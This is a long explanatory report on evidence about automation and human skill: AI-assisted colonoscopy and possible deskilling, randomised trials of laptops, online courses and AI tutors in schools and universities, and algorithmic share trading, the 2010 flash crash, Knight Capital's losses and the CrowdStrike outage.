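On days without AI, the share of patients in whom the endoscopists found adenomas was 6 percentage points lower than before AI arrived (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less attentive and motivated without it. They add that some randomised trials may therefore have overstated AI's benefit, because if the doctors in the comparison group had grown used to AI, they would have done worse than doctors who had never used it.

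The drop could have other explanations. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. Those patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, which would also explain why doctors found fewer with AI than they had before without it. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop, but the centres had not recorded the reason for referral for more than a third of patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 examinations.

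The drop was also largest at the centres with the best results beforehand. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good figures to fall back towards the average. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so we can't tell whether adenoma detection was falling anyway.

A follow-up in Norway was more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three periods. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences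 between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the software is gone. The harm would then be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill, though a hospital that uses AI only on some days would still have the problem. The Norwegian study also counted only larger polyps, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last period.

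Other studies suggest that using AI may not cause lasting harm. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of using AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary, called this reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who trained without it, but the study covered only six trainees. Whether people perform well without AI after learning with it is also a question for pupils who practise with AI tutors and then sit an exam alone.

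Nobody has yet followed radiologists in the same way. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people searching mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected help from software, and the lower sensitivity in Lehman and colleagues' study is consistent with this. MASAI measured radiologists only while they had AI support. If a screening programme uses the 44% reduction in reading workload to employ fewer radiologists, it may struggle to return to two readers when the software fails or a faulty update makes it less accurate. The remaining radiologists may also be out of practice at reading scans without it.

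## Computers, online courses and AI tutors in education

In 2008 Clayton Christensen forecast that about half of American high-school courses would be online by 2019, which did not happen. Researchers have since run trials of laptops, practice software and AI tutors, with results ranging from large gains to large losses. Giving pupils a device or a login alone has rarely raised their scores. Gains have mostly come where pupils regularly spent time on problems they had to work out for themselves, usually with a teacher in charge.

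### Christensen's forecast for schools

Christensen, Michael Horn and Curtis Johnson made the forecast in their book *Disrupting Class*. They thought computers had changed little in education because schools had "crammed" them into ordinary classrooms, in the words of the Christensen Institute, which Christensen and Horn co-founded. Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation suggested starting with people who had no alternative, such as pupils at a rural high school with no foreign language teacher. The three expected that online providers would then improve their courses and lower their prices until they attracted pupils from regular schools too (Education Week, 2008).

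The projection that half of high school courses could be online by 2019 came from an S-shaped curve, which business researchers use to model how a new technology replaces an old one. According to THE Journal's *Half of High School Classes Could Be Online by 2019* (2008), about 1% of courses were online in 2007, 22 times the share in 2000. Christensen and Horn expected 10% within six years. On such a curve, the ratio of online to ordinary courses grows by the same factor in each equal period. The ratio was 1 to 99 in 2007. A tenfold rise in six years would make it 10 to 99 in 2013, or about 9% of courses, and another tenfold rise would make it 100 to 99 in 2019, or about half.

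The evidence behind this calculation was thin. If the share reached 1% after rising 22-fold, it had started at about one course in 2,200. Growth from such a small base looks much the same whether a technology eventually takes over the whole market or levels off at 5%.

*Disrupting Class got the numbers wrong but the theory right* concedes that the 50% forecast "failed to materialize" but defends the book's reasoning. Most American teenagers already had a free school place and a teacher for most subjects, so few of them lacked an alternative to online courses. When the education historian Larry Cuban criticised the forecast, the forecasters replied in Education Next's *Avoid The Hype* that at least 90% of the online learning would be blended with classroom teaching. They also agreed with Cuban that online learning would not disrupt schools. Counting blended courses as online makes the forecast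 hard to test.

### Laptops in Peru

The One Laptop per Child programme gave cheap laptops to children in more than 40 countries. A randomised trial in Peru covered 531 rural primary schools. Schools that received laptops went from about one computer for every eight pupils to more than one per pupil. After 15 months, the programme had not affected achievement or enrolment, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child*.

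*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) used ten years of official records on the same schools and pupils to check whether benefits appeared after the first 15 months. Pupils from the laptop schools were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to enrol at university, and they did no better in secondary school. There was some evidence that the laptops slowed pupils' progress from one grade to the next. Pupils became better at using computers, but their general cognitive skills did not improve.

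Teachers received some training, but their digital skills did not improve and they made little use of the laptops in lessons. Even when a laptop has good lessons on it, a child still needs someone to choose them, explain them and check the work. In *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a summary of the study, Cueto and colleagues call for research on how to build technology into everyday teaching.

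### Mass online courses

From about 2012, universities including Harvard and MIT offered free online courses that anyone could join. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente reported in *Science* in 2019 that about half of the people who registered for those two universities' courses never opened the course material, and only about 3% of registrants completed a course in 2017–18.

That figure makes the courses look worse than they were, since registration was free and many people were only curious. Among those who paid for a certificate, 46% finished. Supporters had hoped to reach people who could not go to university, but almost all the growth in enrolment came from the world's richest countries.

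Completion rates do not measure how much people learned. In a trial published in 2016, William Alpert, Kenneth Couch and Oskar Harmon randomly assigned students in an introductory economics course to one of three formats. Students who took it entirely online scored 5 to 10 points lower on the final exam than those taught in a classroom. Students who had some online material and less time with the instructor did about as well as the classroom group. The trial covered only one course, but Eric Bettinger and colleagues found a similar loss in 2017 at a large for-profit university whose online and classroom sections shared a syllabus and assignments. Students who would have earned about a B− in person earned about a C online.

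### Software that pupils barely use

Many pupils who get educational software hardly use it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes what researchers call the "five-percent problem", in which a tool may work very well for pupils who use it as directed, but only about 5% of pupils do. According to LA School Report, Stanford researchers found that pupils used an AI tutoring programme for about two minutes a week in one district and about five in another, instead of the planned two 30-minute sessions.

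Low use matters because learning takes time. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an estimate that each hour of practice on Khan Academy, a free website with exercises and videos, raises mathematics scores by 0.0047 standard deviations. The median American user practises for only a few hours a year. If every hour had the same effect, three hours would raise scores by 0.014 standard deviations, too little for a teacher to notice, and 30 hours by 0.14.

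Schools can increase practice by setting time aside for it. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal) covers 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. All had Khan Academy, so the study could test the effect of adding structured supervision, which produced large learning gains.

### Mindspark and teaching at the right level

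The best-known success for software came from Delhi, where Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian studied 619 pupils from government schools (*Disrupting Education?*, *American Economic Review*, 2019). A lottery gave about half of the pupils free places at after-school centres, which they could attend for 90 minutes a day, six days a week. They spent half of that time on a program called Mindspark and the other half in a small group with a teaching assistant.

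After four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than losers in mathematics and 0.23 higher in Hindi, even though the winners attended only a little over half of the sessions.

Mindspark worked mainly because it used each pupil's earlier answers to set questions at the level that pupil had reached. The average pupil in the sixth year of school was about two and a half years behind the curriculum in mathematics, and the gap was wider in later years. A teacher with one textbook and 40 pupils has to teach them all the same lesson, and a 13-year-old who cannot yet divide will learn almost nothing from a lesson on algebra. The weakest third of pupils in the comparison group made no measurable progress over the period, whereas weak pupils who used Mindspark gained about as much as strong ones.

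The trial tested the whole package, so some of the gain may have come from the small groups or the extra hours. Muralidharan and colleagues point to another trial in Delhi, in which after-school group lessons without such software had no effect. Oreopoulos and Low add that such software helps most when the teaching it replaces is especially weak, so schools elsewhere may gain less.

A more recent experiment by Chung and colleagues used AI to choose each student's next problem. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* reports that these students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam taken without devices. They spent more time on each task and made more attempts, but did not complete more problems.

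### Practising with ChatGPT

Unlike Mindspark, a chatbot can explain a pupil's own mistake in ordinary language, but it can also do the pupil's homework. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested both possibilities at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The experiment covered nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

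One group of pupils practised with only textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton). Pupils then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* compares the AI groups' results with the textbook group's.

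| Group | Practice problems solved correctly | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No different |

Pupils with GPT Base relied on it too heavily and did worse once it was gone. A school that looked only at practice scores would have missed this and judged both chatbots a great success. The endoscopists who found fewer growths on days without AI already had the skill they needed and may have become less attentive, whereas the Turkish pupils were still learning theirs.

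The hints in GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm, but pupils who used it solved more than twice as many practice problems as those with a textbook and still learned no more. The experiment covered one school and about 15% of a term's mathematics, and used a model that is now old. Better models make fewer mistakes but are also more able to do a pupil's work.

### Gemini in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in which teachers had a much larger role. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classes to use Guided Learning, a setting in Google's Gemini app that leads pupils through a problem with questions. Teachers in both groups received the same one-day training.

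The teachers planned each lesson and wrote the prompts for pupils to type. After an introduction, pupils worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, then discussed what they had learned with the whole class. Google asked for 12 hours of use over eight weeks, and classes averaged about 15 hours.

After eight weeks, pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488), enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of ordinary progress in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that a typical pupil there gains only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year.

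Pupils' conversations with Gemini suggest that they were doing the work themselves. The share of conversations that were attempts to get a solution, weighted by length, fell from about a quarter in the first week to about 1% by late November. Gemini gave a direct solution in 2% of its messages and asked a guiding question in 76%.

Google ran this trial of its own product, but an outside firm wrote and scored the tests. Comparison classes had neither the tablets nor the new lesson format, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from AI. Each school also had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems, and an ordinary school might not have one. The trial ended in December 2025, and nobody has reported whether the gains lasted.

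### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low tested an AI tutor for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which guides pupils without giving answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

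Scores in the grades that used Khan Academy rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year relative to the other grades. Pupils practised for about 30 minutes a week, much more than when schools leave practice up to them, though they seldom consulted the AI tutor, Khanmigo. In the second year, 96% of pupils messaged it at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake.

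| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Short answers to its questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies, such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages | 9.3% |

In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, and pupils' use of it did not detectably change.

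The gain per hour of practice was about 0.007 standard deviations, within the range other researchers have found for Khan Academy without AI. Oreopoulos and Low therefore think most of the gain came from the practice, though they cannot rule out that the tutor helped the pupils who used it.

Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers a larger figure. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* he writes that he wants "to anchor on" 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect on a pupil who stayed in the remedial sessions for the whole second year. Many pupils improved enough to leave, so those assigned to the programme spent only about 61% of the year in it. Dividing the second-year gain of 0.084 by 0.61 gives about 0.14. The adjustment is reasonable, but it assumes that pupils gained nothing from the programme after leaving it. The estimate also covers the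 whole package, including the practice, so it is not evidence that the AI tutor worked.

The programme cost about $15 per pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring costs several thousand dollars and raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. A district that already runs remedial sessions could therefore reasonably buy the software even if no pupils talk to the tutor.

### A chatbot at the University of Maryland

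Barshay reports that the university wanted to offer its own AI assistant to all 40,000 students, and that the provost asked Jing Liu to study it first. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on materials each instructor chose. For *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses in autumn 2025. The trial included 2,379 students.

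Where the researchers could compare sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but that difference might be due to chance. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes, by 0.90 standard deviations.

Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, doubts that the tool caused these losses. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), Bartanen points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it. If it had harmed only those students, they would have had to lose an average of

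0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations,

which would take a student from the middle of the class to almost the bottom. Hardly any teaching tool has effects that large. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* adds that the losses also appeared among students who had access but never used the assistant.

An official AI assistant may have changed how a course ran, for instance by encouraging students to use other chatbots or ask instructors fewer questions. The groups of 15 instructors may also have differed by chance in how they taught or graded. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms students, but it provides no evidence that adding a chatbot to a course page helps them.

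Instructors and students also made little use of the assistant as a tutor. At the end of the term, only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving them one. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

### Instructors who built their own tools

In November 2026 a larger university trial had the opposite result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors in subjects such as statistics and data analysis to design AI tools for their own classes, with technical support. The trial involved about 7,200 students, whose classes were randomly assigned to use the tools immediately or wait a term.

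Students whose classes used the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) on exams that did not allow AI, most of which were supervised and on paper. Some instructors built coaches that questioned students, and others simulated a company's staff for students to interview. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. The researchers included Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who had worked on the Turkish experiment.

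The trial cannot show which designs worked, and its main result is based on only 44 classes in the experimental terms. Instructors who spend weeks building a tool may also think harder about the course, which could raise scores even without AI. Students' engagement and satisfaction did not improve.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | What the tool did | How much pupils used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
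| Turkey, GPT Base | Gave answers | During four practice sessions | 17% lower on the test |
| Turkey, GPT Tutor | Gave hints | During four practice sessions | No difference |
| Sierra Leone | Asked questions | About 15 hours in eight weeks | +0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee | Withheld answers | Regular practice, few conversations | +0.06 to 0.08 a year |
| Maryland | Mostly gave answers | 15% ever used it | −0.37 in matched courses |
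| 19 universities | Mostly required an attempt first | Uneven | +0.32 standard deviations |

The quality of the AI's explanations probably does not account for these differences. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial with 165 pupils in which expert tutors checked each message an AI drafted before it was sent. These pupils did at least as well as those with human tutors alone. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study. But it counted any difference within 0.25 standard deviations as equivalent, a margin almost as large as the gain in Sierra Leone.

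Tools that gave pupils the answers did badly, which fits the idea that pupils learn by doing the reasoning themselves. But GPT Tutor and Khanmigo withheld answers, and neither clearly taught pupils more than they would have learned by practising without AI.

The time pupils spend using these tools also matters, and teachers largely control it. In Sierra Leone, pupils used Gemini because it was part of the lesson. In Tennessee, the daily session ensured that pupils practised, but each pupil chose whether to talk to the tutor. A struggling pupil often cannot say what is confusing, so a chatbot that only responds to questions is little help.

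Involving teachers does not guarantee good results, because teachers can also let AI do their thinking. FutureEd describes a trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in Turkish private schools, in which pupils' engagement fell when teachers used AI. Sungu, one of the researchers, suspects that teachers accepted AI-written lesson plans and homework with too little thought. The teachers in Sierra Leone used Gemini to prepare lessons, but had to decide what each pair of pupils would work on.

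### Which pupils gained

In Sierra Leone, pupils with higher starting scores gained more from Gemini. The estimated gain was 0.25 standard deviations for a pupil with an average starting score, and it was 0.195 higher or lower for each standard deviation the pupil started above or below average. This implies a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for a pupil who started one below.

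The gain also came entirely from the eighth grade, where it was about 0.35 standard deviations. Seventh-grade pupils did slightly worse than their comparison classes, by 0.08 standard deviations. There were only 16 seventh-grade classes, so that loss may not recur, but the average result may not apply to younger pupils.

In Tennessee, no group of pupils clearly gained more than another. At Maryland, estimated losses were more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university. In Chung and colleagues' experiment, where AI chose the next problem, beginners gained most. Mindspark helped weak pupils who were learning nothing in ordinary lessons. Software that finds a pupil's level has reached weaker pupils better than most chatbots have, perhaps because it does not rely on them to ask good questions.

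Google suspects that motivation, digital skills and reading ability hold weaker pupils back. In its trial, though, pupils' initial reading scores made no clear difference to how much they gained. Another study by Liu suggests that letting pupils talk to the software might help. About 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona had access to Goblins, a practice website where they could talk to a cartoon version of their teacher in English, Spanish or several other languages. Barshay reports that Goblins appeared to engage some pupils with disabilities and some who were still learning English. Half of the pupils solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who solved fewer or none. But the practice was not assigned at random, and the pupils who chose to do it may have been keener on mathematics.

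## Electronic share trading

Share traders could not ignore trading programs the way many pupils ignored the software their schools bought. Within about a decade, computers took over most of the work of human dealers on American stock exchanges, and ordinary trades became cheaper. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour, and no news could explain the speed of the fall or the recovery.

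### From dealers to programs

Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so a dealer trades with both, offering to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap between the two prices is called the spread.

Suppose a dealer offers to buy a share at $45.88 and sell it at $45.92. An investor who buys 100 shares and immediately sells them pays $4,592 and gets back $4,588, losing $4. Compared with trading at the midpoint of $45.90, each trade costs $2, which is 2 ÷ 4,590, or about 0.044% (4.4 basis points).

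A market is liquid if people can quickly buy or sell a lot at close to the current price. That requires depth as well as a narrow spread. If only 300 shares are for sale at $45.92, a fund that wants 30,000 will have to pay more for the rest.

On the New York Stock Exchange, a dealer called a specialist ran the trading in each share. Clerks typed in new prices all day and barely kept up. A pension fund that wanted 30,000 IBM shares could hire a broker on the trading floor to buy a few at a time, so that the price did not jump. Brokers later wrote programs to split a large order into pieces and set the time, price and size of each, which is called algorithmic trading. Other firms wrote programs to do the dealer's job, and specialists' share of the exchange's trading fell from about 16% in 1999 to 2.5% in 2007.

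The fastest of these firms are high-frequency traders, which buy and sell thousands of times a day and rarely hold shares for long. The consultancy TABB Group estimated that their share of American share trading rose from 21% in 2005 to 61% in 2009.

### Cheaper trades

Until 2003, specialists had to publish most changes in the best available price by hand. The New York exchange then introduced "autoquote", software that published each change automatically. People gained little from seeing prices slightly sooner, but trading programs could react at once. Electronic messages about the most active shares rose by about 50%.

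The exchange introduced autoquote for six large shares on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others in the next two months and the rest on 27 May. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used this staggered roll-out to estimate how autoquote affected trading costs. They analysed shares of different sizes separately because the exchange had started with large, active shares whose specialists liked new technology.

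Among the largest fifth of the 1,082 shares, the cost of a trade, measured from the midpoint, fell by 0.17 basis points. On the 100 shares in the example, the saving is

$4,590 × 0.000017 ≈ 8 cents.

The researchers found no clear effect in the smallest two-fifths of shares, possibly because the exchange switched most of them on the last day, which left few to compare.

Most of the gain came from a less visible part of the spread. A dealer who offers to sell at $45.92 loses money if good news arrives and someone buys before the dealer can raise the price. Dealers widen the spread to cover such losses. Programs can change their prices faster, so they lose less. For each step up in algorithmic trading in the largest shares, these losses fell by 0.53 basis points, but dealers' remaining revenue rose by 0.35. Investors' costs therefore fell by only

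0.53 − 0.35 = 0.18 basis points.

About two-thirds of the benefit went to the firms supplying the prices, perhaps because few had good programs at first and those that did faced little competition.

The evidence that algorithmic trading narrows spreads is stronger than the evidence on how much. Hendershott and colleagues calculated that a typical swing in algorithmic trading over five years would narrow spreads by 5.82 basis points, which is more than the entire average spread in the largest shares, 5.31 on the same measure. They also warned that their data came from a calm, rising market, and that firms might turn off their programs when prices plunged. Some human dealers had similarly stopped answering their phones in the crash of 1987. Later research suggests that algorithmic trading narrows spreads less after large market falls.

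### The race for speed

Faster programs also made it profitable to be slightly faster than everyone else. Suppose a share in London is on sale at £10.01 when a related price moves and the share becomes worth £10.03. Until the seller cancels the old offer, anyone who accepts it gains 2p. Several firms try to buy while the seller's program tries to cancel, and the first order to reach the exchange succeeds. High-frequency firms therefore put their computers in the same building as the exchange's.

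Ordinary market data record only the winner of such a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used London Stock Exchange messages that included failed attempts to trade or cancel. Each of Britain's 100 largest listed shares had about one race a minute. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

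The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change, but there were so many that they amounted to a tax of about 0.5 basis points on all trading, or about 50p on a £10,000 purchase. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

These findings are compatible with those from New York because the two studies made different comparisons. Hendershott and colleagues compared trading by programs with slower, partly manual trading, while Aquilina and colleagues compared today's electronic markets with electronic markets designed differently. Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, has proposed one such design with Peter Cramton and John Shim. Exchanges would collect orders over a fraction of a second and match them all at once, so traders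 would compete on price instead of speed.

Traders in Chicago behaved similarly. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. About 15 high-frequency accounts did a third of the trading in early May 2010. They did 58% of the buying from other traders' standing offers in the last 100 contracts before a price rise, but 15% in the first 100 at the new price.

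### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September. Kirilenko and colleagues added detail from the records of individual trading accounts. The two studies are not fully independent, because the regulators' report drew on an early version of the Kirilenko paper, and several of the paper's researchers had worked for the CFTC.

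The market was already unusually volatile that afternoon. At 2:32 Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The company had once needed more than five hours to sell a similar number, with people making some of the decisions. This time it used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

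High trading volume does not always mean many willing buyers. If 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would aim to sell about 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then doubled the volume to 40,000 by trading contracts among themselves, the program would aim to sell 3,600, even though nobody new wanted to own any.

High-frequency traders bought from the program at first, but they had little capacity to hold what they bought.

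| E-mini contracts | Number |
|---|---|
| The fund company planned to sell | 75,000 |
| Its program sold by 2:45 | About 35,000 |
| Most that high-frequency traders held at any time | About 4,000 |
| Most that other short-term dealers held at any time | 1,500 |
| Buy orders left at 2:45:28 | Under 1,050 |

Shortly before 2:45:28, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about half of all trading in that time, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The futures price had fallen by about 5% in less than five minutes.

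Other traders spread the fall to share prices. They bought futures, which had become cheap compared with the shares in the index, and sold the shares to profit from the difference. Many firms had set their programs to stop if prices moved unusually far, and these programs stopped at about the same time. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points (*$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street 'flash crash,' report finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2010).

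At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's safety system stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling. Some dealers who had to quote a price but did not intend to trade had posted token prices, such as a penny a share. Once the real buyers had gone, the exchanges matched customers' sell orders with these token prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were nearly back to normal.

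Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades but let others stand. A small investor who had left an instruction to sell if the price dropped could have sold at half the usual price, with no remedy.

### Who was to blame?

Paul Zubulake, an analyst at the research firm Aite Group, concluded that high-frequency traders were not responsible for the May 6 flash crash, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Kirilenko and colleagues' findings partly support him. The relationship between high-frequency traders' buying and price changes was much the same during the fall as on the three previous days, but the relationship for slower dealers changed.

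The fast traders kept their holdings small, as they did on ordinary days. A few thousand contracts were enough when buyers and sellers arrived in similar numbers, but too few to prevent a crash when one seller had 75,000 to sell.

The role of the large sale is also in dispute. Nanex, a market-data firm, argued that the fund company's program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would have put less pressure on prices. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that about half of its orders did that, while the other half sold immediately at the best price available. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, which they said had contributed to the crash. Later analysis of the trading data gave more support to the official explanation.

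### How the system became fragile

The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "tight coupling" for systems in which one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. The E-mini market became tightly coupled when programs replaced people at every step. The earlier sale took five hours, long enough for someone to notice a falling price and stop selling.

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of its eight servers, so that server ran an old program the firm no longer used. The SEC found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that had it.

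When many programs follow similar rules, they fail together. Suppose ten dealers each stop trading on one day in 100. If they stop independently, the chance that all ten stop on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or practically zero. If they all follow the same rule for stopping, all ten stop on one day in 100. An inspector who checked each dealer separately would find the same record in both cases.

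Competition also removes spare capacity that could absorb a shock. The economists Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang have modelled a market in which being constantly ready to trade costs dealers money, so they keep only enough capacity for normal conditions. When a sudden rush of sellers exceeds that capacity, prices have to fall a long way before others will buy, even without bad news. A dealer who held enough money in reserve for a day like 6 May would have higher costs on every other day and could lose business to rivals.

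### Do circuit breakers work?

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when a price moves too far, to give people time to check whether the price makes sense. The five-second pause in Chicago was one, and its timing is good evidence that it helped. But the price may have been about to rise anyway, since it was already low enough to attract buyers.

The SEC and the exchanges extended trading pauses to individual shares from June 2010. A pause also covers options linked to the share, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The exchanges later added limits that prevent trades too far from the recent price, which should rule out sales at a penny.

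These measures have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in shares and funds. Some funds traded well below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not buy or sell the paused shares to bring prices back into line. On four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the American market fell 7%, which triggers a 15-minute halt in all shares. Each time it reopened without a repeat of the 2010 crash, though nobody knows how it would have behaved without the halts.

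Trading halts worked much worse in China. In January 2016 its exchanges began pausing trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing for the day after 7%. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities then dropped it. Traders who expected a halt had a reason to sell before it came, which made the halt more likely. The American threshold is further from ordinary daily movements, so traders have less reason to rush to sell.

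Trading pauses work best when linked markets stop together, but in America different regulators oversee futures and shares. Barnes, in *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, criticised the SEC for describing how strongly futures trading affects share prices without discussing joint supervision. Sudden price swings have also occurred in other markets, as in October 2014, when American government bond prices jumped and fell back within minutes, again with no obvious cause.

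### CrowdStrike and shared software

Shared software outside trading can be fragile in the same way. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, a program that looks for signs of attack on customers' computers. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, so an error there can crash the whole machine. The company updates Falcon often to protect customers quickly against new attacks.

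On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between one part of the software, which expected 21 inputs, and another, which supplied 20. The program tried to read the missing input from memory it should not have used. The company's pre-release checks did not include a test that would have caught this, according to SecurityWeek.

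According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the faulty update was available for 78 minutes, and more than eight million computers had crashed by the time CrowdStrike withdrew it. Many restarted and crashed again, so staff had to repair them one by one. About 99% of Falcon's usual Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

Those computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but the outage disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world, and hospitals cancelled appointments. Large organisations buy security software more often than households do, so the failures were concentrated in computers that many people depended on.

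If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of its customers and waited an hour, it would probably have seen the crashes and stopped. The company has since promised to release such updates in stages. The last customers to get each update will wait longer for protection, but a short delay on ordinary days is worth accepting to avoid millions of crashes.

### Small savings and rare losses

Hendershott and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what autoquote saved investors. About 189 of the largest New York shares traded an average of $112 million each per day. Over 252 trading days a year, that comes to about $5.3 trillion, and 0.17 basis points of it is

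$5.3 trillion × 0.000017 ≈ $90 million a year.

That saving came from one improvement in one group of shares, and the whole shift from human dealers to programs probably saved much more.

The losses from the 2010 crash are harder to add up. Most were transfers from people who sold at half price to buyers who made a large profit. Knight's loss fell on its own shareholders. The total savings are almost certainly larger than the total damage so far.

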